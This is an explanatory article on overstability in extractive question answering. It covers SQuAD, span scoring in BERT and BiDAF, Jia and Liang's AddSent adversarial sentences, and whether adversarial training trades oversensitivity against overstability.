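# Overstability in question answering: why models give confident answers to questions whose meaning has changed

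## How extractive question answering works

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that studies programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Some of these programs query a database, some search a large collection of documents, and some rely only on what they learned in training. In the simplest setting, as in a school comprehension exercise, the program receives one short text, called the passage, and one question about it. An extractive reading model answers by selecting a span, a continuous stretch of words in the passage, and returning it unchanged. Research on these models introduced the term "overstability" for the failure in which a model keeps its answer after the meaning of the question has changed.

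### The task and SQuAD 1.1

Most of that research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). One of its passages defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the one-word span "gravity". Another question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and its answer is "within a cloud". Both answers appear word for word in the passage.

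*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions of this kind on 536 Wikipedia articles. The researchers drew the articles at random from the 10,000 that ranked highest by Wikipedia's internal links, split them into paragraphs and dropped any paragraph shorter than 500 characters. Crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The researchers asked them to use their own words and disabled copy-and-paste, so that questions would not just repeat the text. This seems to have worked reasonably well. In a hand-labeled sample of 192 questions, 64.1 percent differed in sentence structure from the sentence holding the answer, and 33.3 percent used a synonym for an important word in it. About a third of the answers are names of people, places or other entities, about a third are common noun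 phrases, and about a fifth are dates or other numbers.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1, the release that most later papers use, comes with an answer in its paragraph, because the person who wrote the question also had to highlight the answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes this as a guarantee. (A later release, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that have no answer in the passage.) Rajpurkar and colleagues also showed the development and test questions to other workers, who could submit a question without marking an answer. At least one worker did so for 2.6 percent of the questions, but the dataset still lists an answer for them.

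Because the passage is guaranteed to contain the answer, the program only has to select the right span. A passage of $n$ words contains $n(n+1)/2$ spans, so a typical SQuAD passage, which is 100 to 150 words long according to lecture slides from Princeton University, has between 5,050 and 11,325 candidates. Rajpurkar and colleagues shortened the list for their baseline model by considering only spans that form a grammatical unit, such as a noun phrase. Only 77.3 percent of the correct answers in the development set are such units, so the baseline could never return the others exactly. Later models avoid this problem by scoring words instead of spans.

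### Three models of 2016 to 2019

In *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) built BiDAF, a network of about 2.6 million parameters designed for reading comprehension. It compares every word of the passage with every word of the question. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a general-purpose network of up to 340 million parameters to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia, then trained it briefly on SQuAD, a stage called fine-tuning. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design and trained it for longer on about ten times as much text.

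All three choose a span in nearly the same way. BERT's version is the simplest to write down.

### From word scores to an answer

First, BERT joins the question and the passage into a single sequence with a separator between them. The network turns each word (strictly, each piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and everything around it. This includes the question, so the word "gravity" in the passage has one vector when the question is about causes and another when it is about places. The question can affect the answer only by changing these vectors. BiDAF instead brings in the question by adding to each passage word a weighted average of the question words that most resemble it.

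Next, the model gives every passage word two scores, one for how well it would serve as the first word of the answer and one for how well it would serve as the last. If $T_i$ is the vector of word $i$, the start score is $a_i = S \cdot T_i$ and the end score is $b_i = E \cdot T_i$, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The model learns the vectors $S$ and $E$ during fine-tuning, and they are all that Devlin and colleagues needed to add to the general network for this task. Each has 1,024 entries in the larger BERT.

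The score of a span that starts at word $i$ and ends at word $j$ is the sum $a_i + b_j$, and the end may not come before the start. A softmax then turns these sums into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each sum, and divides each result by the total over all spans:

$$P(i,j) = \frac{\exp(a_i + b_j)}{\sum_{k \le l} \exp(a_k + b_l)}$$

Every span receives a probability above zero, the probabilities add up to 1, and the model returns the span with the highest one.

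Implementations differ in where they put the softmax. PaddleNLP, a software library for language processing, applies a single softmax to the scores on its list of candidate answers, as in the formula. BERT and BiDAF apply one softmax to the start scores and another to the end scores. BiDAF then picks the span for which the product of the two probabilities is largest, while BERT compares the sums directly. The answer is the same either way. Write $Z_a$ for the total of $\exp(a_k)$ over all words and $Z_b$ for the total of $\exp(b_l)$. The product is

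$$\frac{\exp(a_i)}{Z_a} \cdot \frac{\exp(b_j)}{Z_b} = \frac{\exp(a_i + b_j)}{Z_a Z_b}$$

and the denominator on the right is the same for every span, so the order of the spans does not change. The probabilities themselves come out a little lower, because the separate version also spends some probability on impossible pairs whose end precedes their start.

Training adjusts all the network's parameters so that the words the crowdworkers marked score higher. The loss for each question is $-\log p_{\text{start}} - \log p_{\text{end}}$, where $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{end}}$ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct first and last words. With natural logarithms, a correct start word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Raising the probability of the correct words lowers the total probability of the other words in the passage,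 so training on SQuAD 1.1 consists entirely of raising one span above the others in its passage.

### An invented example

Take this made-up passage: "Anna Brandt built the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1871, and her son repaired it in 1902." The question is "When did Anna Brandt build the lighthouse?" Suppose for the moment that the model considers only three spans, with scores that are also made up:

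| Span | Start score | End score | Sum | exp(sum) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1871" | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 8,103 | 0.844 |
| "in 1871" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1,097 | 0.114 |
| "1902" | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 403 | 0.042 |

The model returns "1871". The first two spans end on the same word, so they have the same end score and differ only in their start scores. The sum for "1871" is two points higher, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as "in 1871", since $\exp(2)$ is about 7.4. The probabilities depend only on the differences between sums, so adding 100 points to every sum would leave the last column unchanged. PaddleNLP's code uses this to keep the numbers small, subtracting the highest score from all the others before it takes exponentials.

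A real model would also score the remaining spans, including some that make no sense as answers. For example, the span from "1871" to "1902" combines the start score of the first date with the end score of the second, for a total of 5.0 + 2.5 = 7.5, which is higher than the total for "in 1871". Adding this fourth candidate lowers the probability of "1871" from 0.844 to 0.710, although its own scores have not changed.

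### Confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives, which is 0.844 in the table. An extractive reading model divides a total probability of 1 among the spans of one passage, so its confidence is the share assigned to the span it chooses. Answers with a confidence of 0.84 are not necessarily right 84 percent of the time, so one has to check this against data.

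Seo and colleagues used confidence to combine the answers of twelve copies of BiDAF, each trained from scratch. They added up the copies' confidence in each proposed answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This method answered 73.3 percent of SQuAD's test questions exactly right, compared with 68.0 percent for a single copy.

### Exact match and F1

That last figure is an exact match score, the stricter of two measures that Rajpurkar and colleagues defined for SQuAD. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the predicted span is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". In the lighthouse example, if "1871" were the only reference answer, "in 1871" would score zero.

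F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference words that also occur in the prediction:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a question on which one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Take the short version as the reference and the long one as the prediction. Without the article, the prediction has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 is then (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. Word order plays no part. Where a question has several reference answers, it receives the highest F1 that the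 prediction achieves against any of them, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. (Seo and colleagues describe F1 as a measure over characters, but the definition in the SQuAD paper is over words.)

The development and test questions have at least three reference answers each, so people can be scored too. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second person's answer as a prediction and the others as references. On SQuAD 1.0, people scored 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1. Most mismatches occurred when people agreed on the answer but highlighted different amounts of the phrase. Devlin and colleagues list human scores of 82.3 percent exact match and 91.2 percent F1 for SQuAD 1.1.

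Models soon passed the human scores. In 2016, a single BiDAF model reached an F1 of 77.3 on the test questions. In 2018, a single BERT model with some extra training on another set of questions reached 91.8. RoBERTa reached 94.6 on the development questions in 2019, with 88.9 percent exact match. I would not read too much into the comparison with people, since a model can gain several points of exact match just by learning where crowdworkers tend to end their highlighted answers.

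### How a large language model answers from a passage

A large language model does the same exercise by writing an answer rather than selecting a span. The user puts the passage and the question into the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model writes a reply one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. The reply may be a span copied from the passage, a paraphrase, a full sentence, or something that occurs nowhere in the passage.

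Such a model usually processes text from left to right, so the vector for a word depends only on what came before it. This works poorly for choosing spans. When Devlin and colleagues restricted a smaller BERT in this way, its F1 on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 87.9 to 77.8. Writing the answer avoids most of this problem, because the model has processed the whole passage and question before it produces the first word.

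Confidence is harder to measure when a model writes its answer instead of extracting it from the passage. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of one particular reply, but "1871", "in 1871" and "She built it in 1871" all give the same answer, and the probability is split among them. Exact match also becomes a harsh measure, because a correct sentence almost never matches a short reference span exactly.

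The larger difference between an extractive model and a large language model is in what each can output. The span formula divides all the probability among stretches of the passage, so an extractive model trained on SQuAD 1.1 must return one of them. It would need an extra output to abstain, or decline to answer. A large language model doesn't need one, because it can write "The passage does not say" with its ordinary vocabulary.

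## What overstability means

A reader has to ignore changes to a text that preserve its meaning and notice changes that alter it. Early research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a program fail, mostly dealt with image classifiers that could not ignore harmless changes. Singh's *Questioning Question Answering Answers* includes a well-known case in which a program labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, the program labels it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

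Jia and Liang argued in 2017 that image classifiers are overly sensitive, while reading models have the opposite weakness, overstability. They define overstability as the inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. For example, a reading model may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as interchangeable. The sentences share most of their words but are about different people and years.

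### Adding a sentence to the passage

To measure this, they wrote a procedure called AddSent, which adds one misleading sentence to the end of a passage and leaves the question alone. It has four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and swaps names and numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
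2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. A fixed list has one for each of 26 types, and in this case it supplies "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people clean it up. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, then three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

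The sentence is silly, but it should not mislead anyone who notices that NBC is not ABC. Several versions may remain after the fourth step. AddSent tests them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder procedure, AddOneSent, picks a version at random without running the model.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. AddSent lowered the models' average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4 and people's from 92.6 to 79.5. The human drop is exaggerated because AddSent keeps the worst result of up to five attempts, which means it also includes ordinary mistakes. On AddOneSent, which is a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8 on average.

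The models' wrong answers mostly came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models answered exactly right before the change and wrong after it. In 96.6 percent of these failures, the model chose a span in the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3 percent.

### Why a changed answer can count as overstability

The name "overstability" seems wrong at first, because the model looks too sensitive: its answer changes even though AddSent doesn't change the question or the correct answer.

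Comparing sentences instead of passages makes overstability easier to understand. "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution" would answer the question. If "ABC" is replaced with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", the sentence no longer answers it. A model that takes "Central Park" from the edited sentence has treated it like the original, even though the edit changed the meaning.

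Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, make the same point about image classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels one picture of a 3 correctly but labels another as an 8. Its output changed between the two 3s when it should have stayed the same. It also gave the second 3 the same label as a real 8, when the labels should differ. If there is no limit on how far apart the compared pictures may be, the same error counts as either failure, depending on which picture the mislabelled 3 is compared with.

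Jia and Liang did not run the models on the ABC version of the sentence, so they proposed overstability to explain the errors without observing it directly. One of their findings supports this explanation quite well. Of the questions on which a group of BiDAF models kept its correct answer, 32.7 percent had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8 percent of those on which it failed. Changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it, so a model that relies on shared words should do better on short questions.

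Some of the damage from added text must have a cause other than the text's resemblance to an answer. A variant called AddCommon searches for the string of common English words that lowers performance the most, without drawing words from the question, and appends it to the passage. This reduced the average F1 of the four main models from 75.7 to 46.1, although such a string does not resemble an answer to any question.

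### Changing the question

One can also test for overstability by changing the question instead of the passage, and Singh uses the word for this case. One of his passages describes the Rhine as the second-longest river in Central and Western Europe, after the Danube. BiDAF correctly answers "the Danube" when asked for the longest river there, but it gives the same answer when asked for the second longest.

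To put this generally, write $t$ for the passage, $q$ for the original question and $q'$ for the altered one. Let $f(t,q)$ be the model's answer and $A(t,q)$ the correct answer, where "no answer" is one of the values that $A$ can take. The model is overstable on this pair of questions if

$$f(t,q') = f(t,q) \quad \text{although} \quad A(t,q') \neq A(t,q)$$

If two questions have different answers and the model gives the same answer to both, at least one of its answers is wrong. If it got the original question wrong, we learn nothing new from the altered one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) deal with this for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, where their definition considers only inputs that the model originally got right. The same condition makes sense for question answering.

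The lighthouse passage from the previous section ("Anna Brandt built the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1871, and her son repaired it in 1902") can illustrate the differences. The original question is "When did Anna Brandt build the lighthouse?", and its answer is "1871".

| Change | Correct answer afterwards | Model's answer before and after | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question becomes "When did her son repair the lighthouse?" | "1902" | "1871", "1871" | Overstability |
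| The question becomes "In what year did Anna Brandt construct the lighthouse?" | "1871" | "1871", "1902" | Oversensitivity |
| The passage gains "Carl Brandt built the Port Avery lighthouse in 1888." | "1871" | "1871", "1888" | Distraction |
| The question becomes "When did her son repair the lighthouse?" | "1902" | "1902", "1902" | Error on the original question |

AddSent produces distraction. This may well have the same cause as the failure in the first row, since in both cases the model overlooks a difference between the question and a sentence that resembles it. But a model could pass one test and fail the other, because AddSent adds a new wrong answer for the model to choose, while altering the question leaves it with the same spans as before.

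A model can also be wrong about an altered question without being overstable. Suppose the question becomes "When did Anna Brandt repair the lighthouse?" The passage does not say that she ever repaired it, so the model should abstain. If the model still returns "1871", its answer to the original question, it is overstable. An answer of "1902" would be just as wrong but not overstable, because the model's answer changed when the question did.

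The definition also requires that the altered question still make sense. Singh describes a program that answers questions about pictures. Asked what a moustache is made of, it answers "banana", apparently correctly. It also answers "bananas" when asked what the eyes are made of, and "banana" when the whole question is "What?" The answer about the eyes is a clear case of overstability, but the answer to "What?" is not, because that question has no correct answer that could differ from the original one. Tramèr and colleagues likewise exclude images that a person could not label. A sensible question that the passage does not answer still meets the requirement, because it has a correct response, which is to abstain.

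### Other names for the failure

The terminology is inconsistent. Tong Niu and Mohit Bansal wrote about "over-stability" in dialogue systems in 2018. Johannes Welbl and colleagues used "undersensitivity" in the title of a 2020 paper on reading comprehension. Jacobsen and colleagues call the failure "excessive invariance", after the mathematical term for staying the same under a change. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the existing names confusing, so in *Balanced Adversarial Training* they introduced "obstinate" for inputs on which a model wrongly keeps its answer and "fickle" for inputs on which it wrongly changes it.

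Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, call overstability "over-confidence". In their example, a model answers "New York" to the question "Which city in America is the largest in 1790s?" and still answers "New York" when "Canada" replaces "America". This is the failure defined above, but the name is unfortunate because a model that keeps its old answer after the question's meaning changes is overstable whether its confidence is 0.9 or 0.3.

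### One model, both failures

A model can be both overstable and oversensitive, although the two sound like opposites. BiDAF shows both faults on Singh's Rhine passage. It ignores the word "second", which changes the meaning of a question, but adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changes its answer from 1230km to "More than 1,050,000", which is the population of Cologne. Doubling the question mark changed BiDAF's answer in 3 percent of the examples in Singh's test.

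Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested for both failures on a larger scale with *DuReader_robust*, a dataset of Chinese questions and passages from the search engine Baidu. It includes about 1,200 items for oversensitivity and 800 for overstability. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ERNIE, a similar model from Baidu.

The test for oversensitivity used rephrased questions. One passage says that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. BERT answers correctly when asked which is more expensive, but gives the opposite answer when asked which has the higher price. BERT changed its answer for 22.7 percent of the rephrased questions, ERNIE for 19.9 percent and RoBERTa for 16.4 percent.

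One test of overstability, in Jia and Liang's sense, uses passages that naturally contain text resembling the question but not answering it. One passage explains that people used to think the string around a rice dumpling came from hemp leaves, when it comes from the palm tree. Asked where the string comes from, BERT picks hemp. BERT's F1 was 38.4 on these items, compared with 80.9 on the ordinary test questions. RoBERTa's was 47.0, compared with 84.2.

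These scores exaggerate how common the failure is. Language experts wrote the trap questions, and Tang and colleagues kept a question only if ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong, so the low scores partly result from the selection. They selected half of the rephrased questions in a similar way. Comparing easier and harder items is more informative. The two smaller models, BERT and ERNIE, did worse the more closely the trap resembled the question, and all three models changed their answers more often the more a paraphrase differed from the original wording. One would expect both patterns from models that rely heavily on shared words, because such a model misses a change of meaning when only one word is replaced and changes its answer when a paraphrase replaces many.

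### Does curing one failure worsen the other?

The usual remedy for oversensitivity is adversarial training, in which altered inputs are added to the training data with their original answers. This teaches a model to keep its answer under certain changes, so it could easily make overstability worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports this effect in image classifiers. Classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely to miss a change in what the picture showed than classifiers without that training.

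Tramèr and colleagues explain why. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes the model should ignore, and the rule is normally to ignore every change smaller than some distance $\varepsilon$. This works only if every input with the same correct label is closer to the original than any input with a different label. Suppose the nearest input with a different label is at distance $\varepsilon^*$, and some input with the same label is further away.

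- If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, the training does not cover the distant input with the same label, and the model may still get it wrong.
- If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the training covers the nearby input with a different label, and a model that has learned its lesson will get that one wrong.

No choice of $\varepsilon$ rules out both errors. A better measure of distance would rule out both, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the original task, because with such a measure one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbor.

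Chen and colleagues apply this argument to text. Zhou and colleagues' question about New York illustrates it, if we measure distance by the number of words changed. Replacing "America" with "Canada" changes one word and makes the old answer wrong, while replacing "1790s" with "the nineties of the 18th century" swaps one word for six and doesn't change the answer. Any distance limit large enough to allow the paraphrase therefore also allows the change to "Canada".

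The experiments by Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which researchers had made classifiers strongly resistant to such changes. One of these classifiers came with a mathematical guarantee that it would give the original label for 87 percent of the test images after any edit that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A member of the team edited 50 digits by hand within that limit so that they looked like different digits. The classifier agreed with human raters on only 12 percent of them. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but it also covers images that no longer show the original digit.

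An automated version of the attack was weaker but could be used to compare classifiers. On images where people now saw a different digit, a standard classifier's answer matched the new digit 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 percent for five classifiers trained to resist changes to the image. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped somewhat, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than the standard one.

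So the trade-off is real for this kind of training. It does not follow that every remedy has the same cost, because one can also train on examples where the answer should change. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST. Their untreated classifier was right about 80.0 percent of the digits that someone had redrawn as other digits, and about none of those with adversarial noise. Training against noise alone moved these figures to 57.9 and 88.9 percent. Training on both kinds at once gave 71.0 and 79.0 percent. That is a much better bargain, but the classifier was still worse at noticing redrawn digits than before any treatment. (They tested on only 100 images of each kind.)

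The results for language are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked the models either by swapping words for synonyms, which should not change the label, or by swapping a word for its antonym, which usually should. Training BERT to withstand synonyms with a method called SAFER cut the success rate of the synonym attack from 36.6 to 10.6 percent but raised that of the antonym attack from 57.5 to 63.3 percent. A more conventional form of adversarial training reduced the synonym figure to 21.7 percent and left the antonym figure almost unchanged, at 56.5 percent. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, the conventional method lowered BERT's antonym figure from 44.9 to 36.3 percent. When the attack added or removed a negation instead, there was a significant trade-off only on the second task. Chen and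 colleagues claim in their abstract only that standard adversarial training "may" make models more vulnerable to such attacks, and their results do not justify a stronger claim.

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT with both kinds of example, moving its internal representation of a sentence closer to that of the synonym version and further from that of the antonym version. On the first task, this lowered the antonym figure to 34.3 percent and the synonym figure to 25.7 percent, both better than with ordinary training. However, the model is less robust to synonyms than a model trained only for that.

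For question answering itself, the best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues. They made one set of examples in which the meaning changes, from AddSent passages and unanswerable questions, and another in which it does not, by substituting synonyms. They trained Mnemonic Reader, a model of BiDAF's generation, and BERT on different mixtures, with these F1 scores:

| Model | Training examples | F1 where the meaning changes | F1 where it does not |
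|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader | Ordinary only | 41.9 | 67.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Changed meaning | 69.9 | 52.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Same meaning | 35.5 | 69.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Ordinary and both kinds | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| BERT | Ordinary only | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| BERT | Changed meaning | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| BERT | Same meaning | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| BERT | Ordinary and both kinds | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Training BERT only on examples with a changed meaning cut its F1 on paraphrases from 73.1 to 26.4. Perhaps it learned to abstain whenever the passage lacked an added sentence, since that would separate the unanswerable questions in its training data from the AddSent ones, but Zhou and colleagues do not test this. When trained on ordinary examples and both kinds of altered example, BERT improved on both tests but lost 3.7 points of F1 on ordinary questions. Mnemonic Reader still lost a little on paraphrases,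 but it gained on both tests, to 72.4 and 69.7, when Zhou and colleagues also used dictionaries to check whether the names and descriptive words in the question matched those in the sentence containing the answer.

It therefore seems possible to reduce both failures at once, at least with a model as strong as BERT and training examples of both kinds. However, most of the evidence is about misleading sentences in the passage. Zhou and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the test for changed meaning because most of their models had learned to choose "unanswerable" as a strategy.

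## When a changed question has no answer in the passage

An unchanged answer is a mistake only if the edit changed the correct answer, and not every edit does. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) altered questions automatically by replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or a name with another name. This can produce a sensible new question, as when "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?", but it can also produce nonsense such as "Who built the monks?"

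### Four outcomes of an edit

The table below shows the four possibilities. The passage is again "Anna Brandt built the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1871, and her son repaired it in 1902." The original question is "When did Anna Brandt build the Port Ellery lighthouse?", and the model has answered "1871".

| Outcome | Altered question | Correct response | Is "1871" now an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | "In what year did Anna Brandt construct the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | "1871" | No |
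| Another answer in the passage | "When did Anna Brandt's son repair the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | "1902" | Yes |
| No answer in the passage | "When did Anna Brandt paint the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | Abstain | Yes, if the model may use only the passage |
| No sensible question | "When did Anna Brandt drink the Port Ellery lighthouse?" | Unclear | Unclear |

An edit that isn't a paraphrase can still leave the answer unchanged. The passage has only one lighthouse, so deleting "Port Ellery" from the question doesn't change the answer. Replacing it with "Port Avery" is a harder case. Strictly speaking, the passage doesn't answer the new question, but a person would probably suspect a mistake and give the date while pointing out the wrong name.

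Welbl and colleagues' program changed "annual carriage fees" to "every year carriage fees" in one question, and BERT was right to keep its answer of £30m. The program also replaced "the United States" with "Tuvalu" in a question about when the country withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord, which made the old date wrong.

Welbl and colleagues checked by hand a sample of altered questions on which BERT had kept its answer and become more confident in it:

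| Result of the edit | Names replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible question with a different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| Same answer as before | 5% | 15% |
| Incoherent question | 5% | 24% |
| Ungrammatical question | 6% | 10% |

So if a test replaces ordinary words automatically and counts every kept answer as a failure, about half of the apparent failures are doubtful. Replacing names is much safer. Harmless edits are probably more common in this sample than among edits in general, because the sample contains only kept answers and a good model keeps its answer after a paraphrase.

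### The premises of the charge

One can write out the charge of overstability against a model as five premises:

1. The model answered the original question correctly.
2. The altered question makes sense.
3. The old answer is wrong for the altered question.
4. The model was able to give a correct response instead.
5. The model gave the old answer.

The conclusion that the model failed to take in the changed words depends on the premise that it could have responded correctly. The definition of overstability in the previous section does not require this premise, but without it the fault may lie with the task instead of the model.

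All five premises can hold when the passage contains a different answer to the changed question. They can hold even for a model that was trained on SQuAD 1.1 and cannot abstain, because the model can still select the correct span, "1902". If it returns "1871" when asked about the repair, it is clearly wrong. These are the clearest cases, although someone has to work out the new answer to each changed question.

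After a paraphrase the old answer is still right, so keeping it is not evidence of overstability. The evidence is also weak when the edit produces a question like "Who built the monks?" One could argue that a model should abstain, since no span names a builder of monks, but a reader might equally guess that the person meant "monastery" and answer that question. Welbl and colleagues find it remarkable that BERT became more confident in its old answer after such edits. This suggests that BERT made little use of the replaced word, but with no agreed correct response, it is weaker evidence of overstability than keeping the old answer when the changed question makes sense.

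When the passage contains no answer, it can be disputed whether keeping the old answer is an error, for two reasons. First, a SQuAD 1.1 model must return some span, and every span is wrong, so returning the old one is no worse than returning another. Welbl and colleagues also tried their edits on SQuAD 1.1 and warned that the results are difficult to interpret for this reason. Second, the old answer may be true. The passage doesn't rule out that Anna Brandt painted the lighthouse in 1871, so the answer "1871" is unsupported, but it counts as wrong only if the model has to rely on the passage.

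The requirement that the model got the original question right is easy to overlook. In an example from Jia and Liang, the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?", and their procedure added the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" to the passage. The model answered "corruption". That answer would have been wrong even if the added sentence had been about Kenya, because "Kenya is curbing corruption" doesn't explain how Kenya does it, so overlooking the change of country doesn't fully explain the error.

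Even when every premise holds, the conclusion is a claim about what caused the error. A model might detect the change and still give the old answer the highest score.

### How crowdworkers made SQuAD 2.0

A model can be tested fairly on altered questions without answers only if it can abstain, and to learn this it needs training questions for which abstaining is correct. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) supplied such questions by creating SQuAD 2.0, which combines SQuAD 1.1 with 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. They argued that because every question in SQuAD 1.1 was guaranteed to have an answer, models could pick whichever span seemed most related to the question without checking that the text supported it.

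Each new question had to fit the topic of its paragraph, since otherwise a model could detect the unanswerable ones by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer, meaning a wrong span of the type the question requires. If someone asks which company was founded in 1992 and the paragraph mentions no company, a model can abstain for that reason alone.

One paragraph in the dataset lists conservation measures, including a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, and the plausible answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

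Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write up to five such questions per paragraph and highlight a plausible answer to each. The workers saw the paragraph's existing questions, and the instructions showed them how to alter one. The example took "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replaced the programme's name with "the local government". The paragraph mentions local government but doesn't give its definition of decentralization. The plausible answer was the programme's definition, which correctly answers the original question.

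A model is overstable in the exact sense if it answers the original question correctly and then gives "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the answer to the changed one. Most of SQuAD 2.0 cannot be used to test for this, because the dataset does not pair each unanswerable question with an original. Without the original for comparison, "Bald Eagle Protection Act" might be the model's default answer to any question about that paragraph.

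To remove careless work, Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the questions of any worker who wrote 25 or fewer on an article. In the final dataset, a third of the training questions (43,498 of 130,319) and about half of the development and test questions are unanswerable.

### The types of unanswerable question

Rajpurkar and colleagues then read 100 unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by what made each one unanswerable:

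| Type | Share | Content of the paragraph | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap (a different name, number or date) | 21% | The Third Assessment Report projected a rise in sea level of 9–88 cm | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
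| Mutual exclusion (the question rules out what the paragraph describes) | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle and returned | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
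| Other cases in which the paragraph implies no answer | 24% | Researchers concluded that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

The SQuAD 2.0 sample is more varied than Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. In 100 failures of a group of BiDAF models, they found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17, with some sentences containing more than one change. Entity swaps and antonyms together make up only 41 percent of the SQuAD 2.0 sample. The largest group is questions that the paragraph neither answers nor contradicts, which a model cannot detect just by checking for a word that conflicts with the text.

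The questions in the last row are noise in the dataset, and a model that finds the right answer to them scores zero. With a sample of only 100, their true share could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 percent. If it is also 7 percent in the test set, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points overall.

### Scores from 2018 to the present

On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and answering with any span earns zero. Because 48.9 percent of the test questions have no answer, a program that always abstains scores 48.9 F1. This makes the scores look better than they are, since the same program would score zero on SQuAD 1.1.

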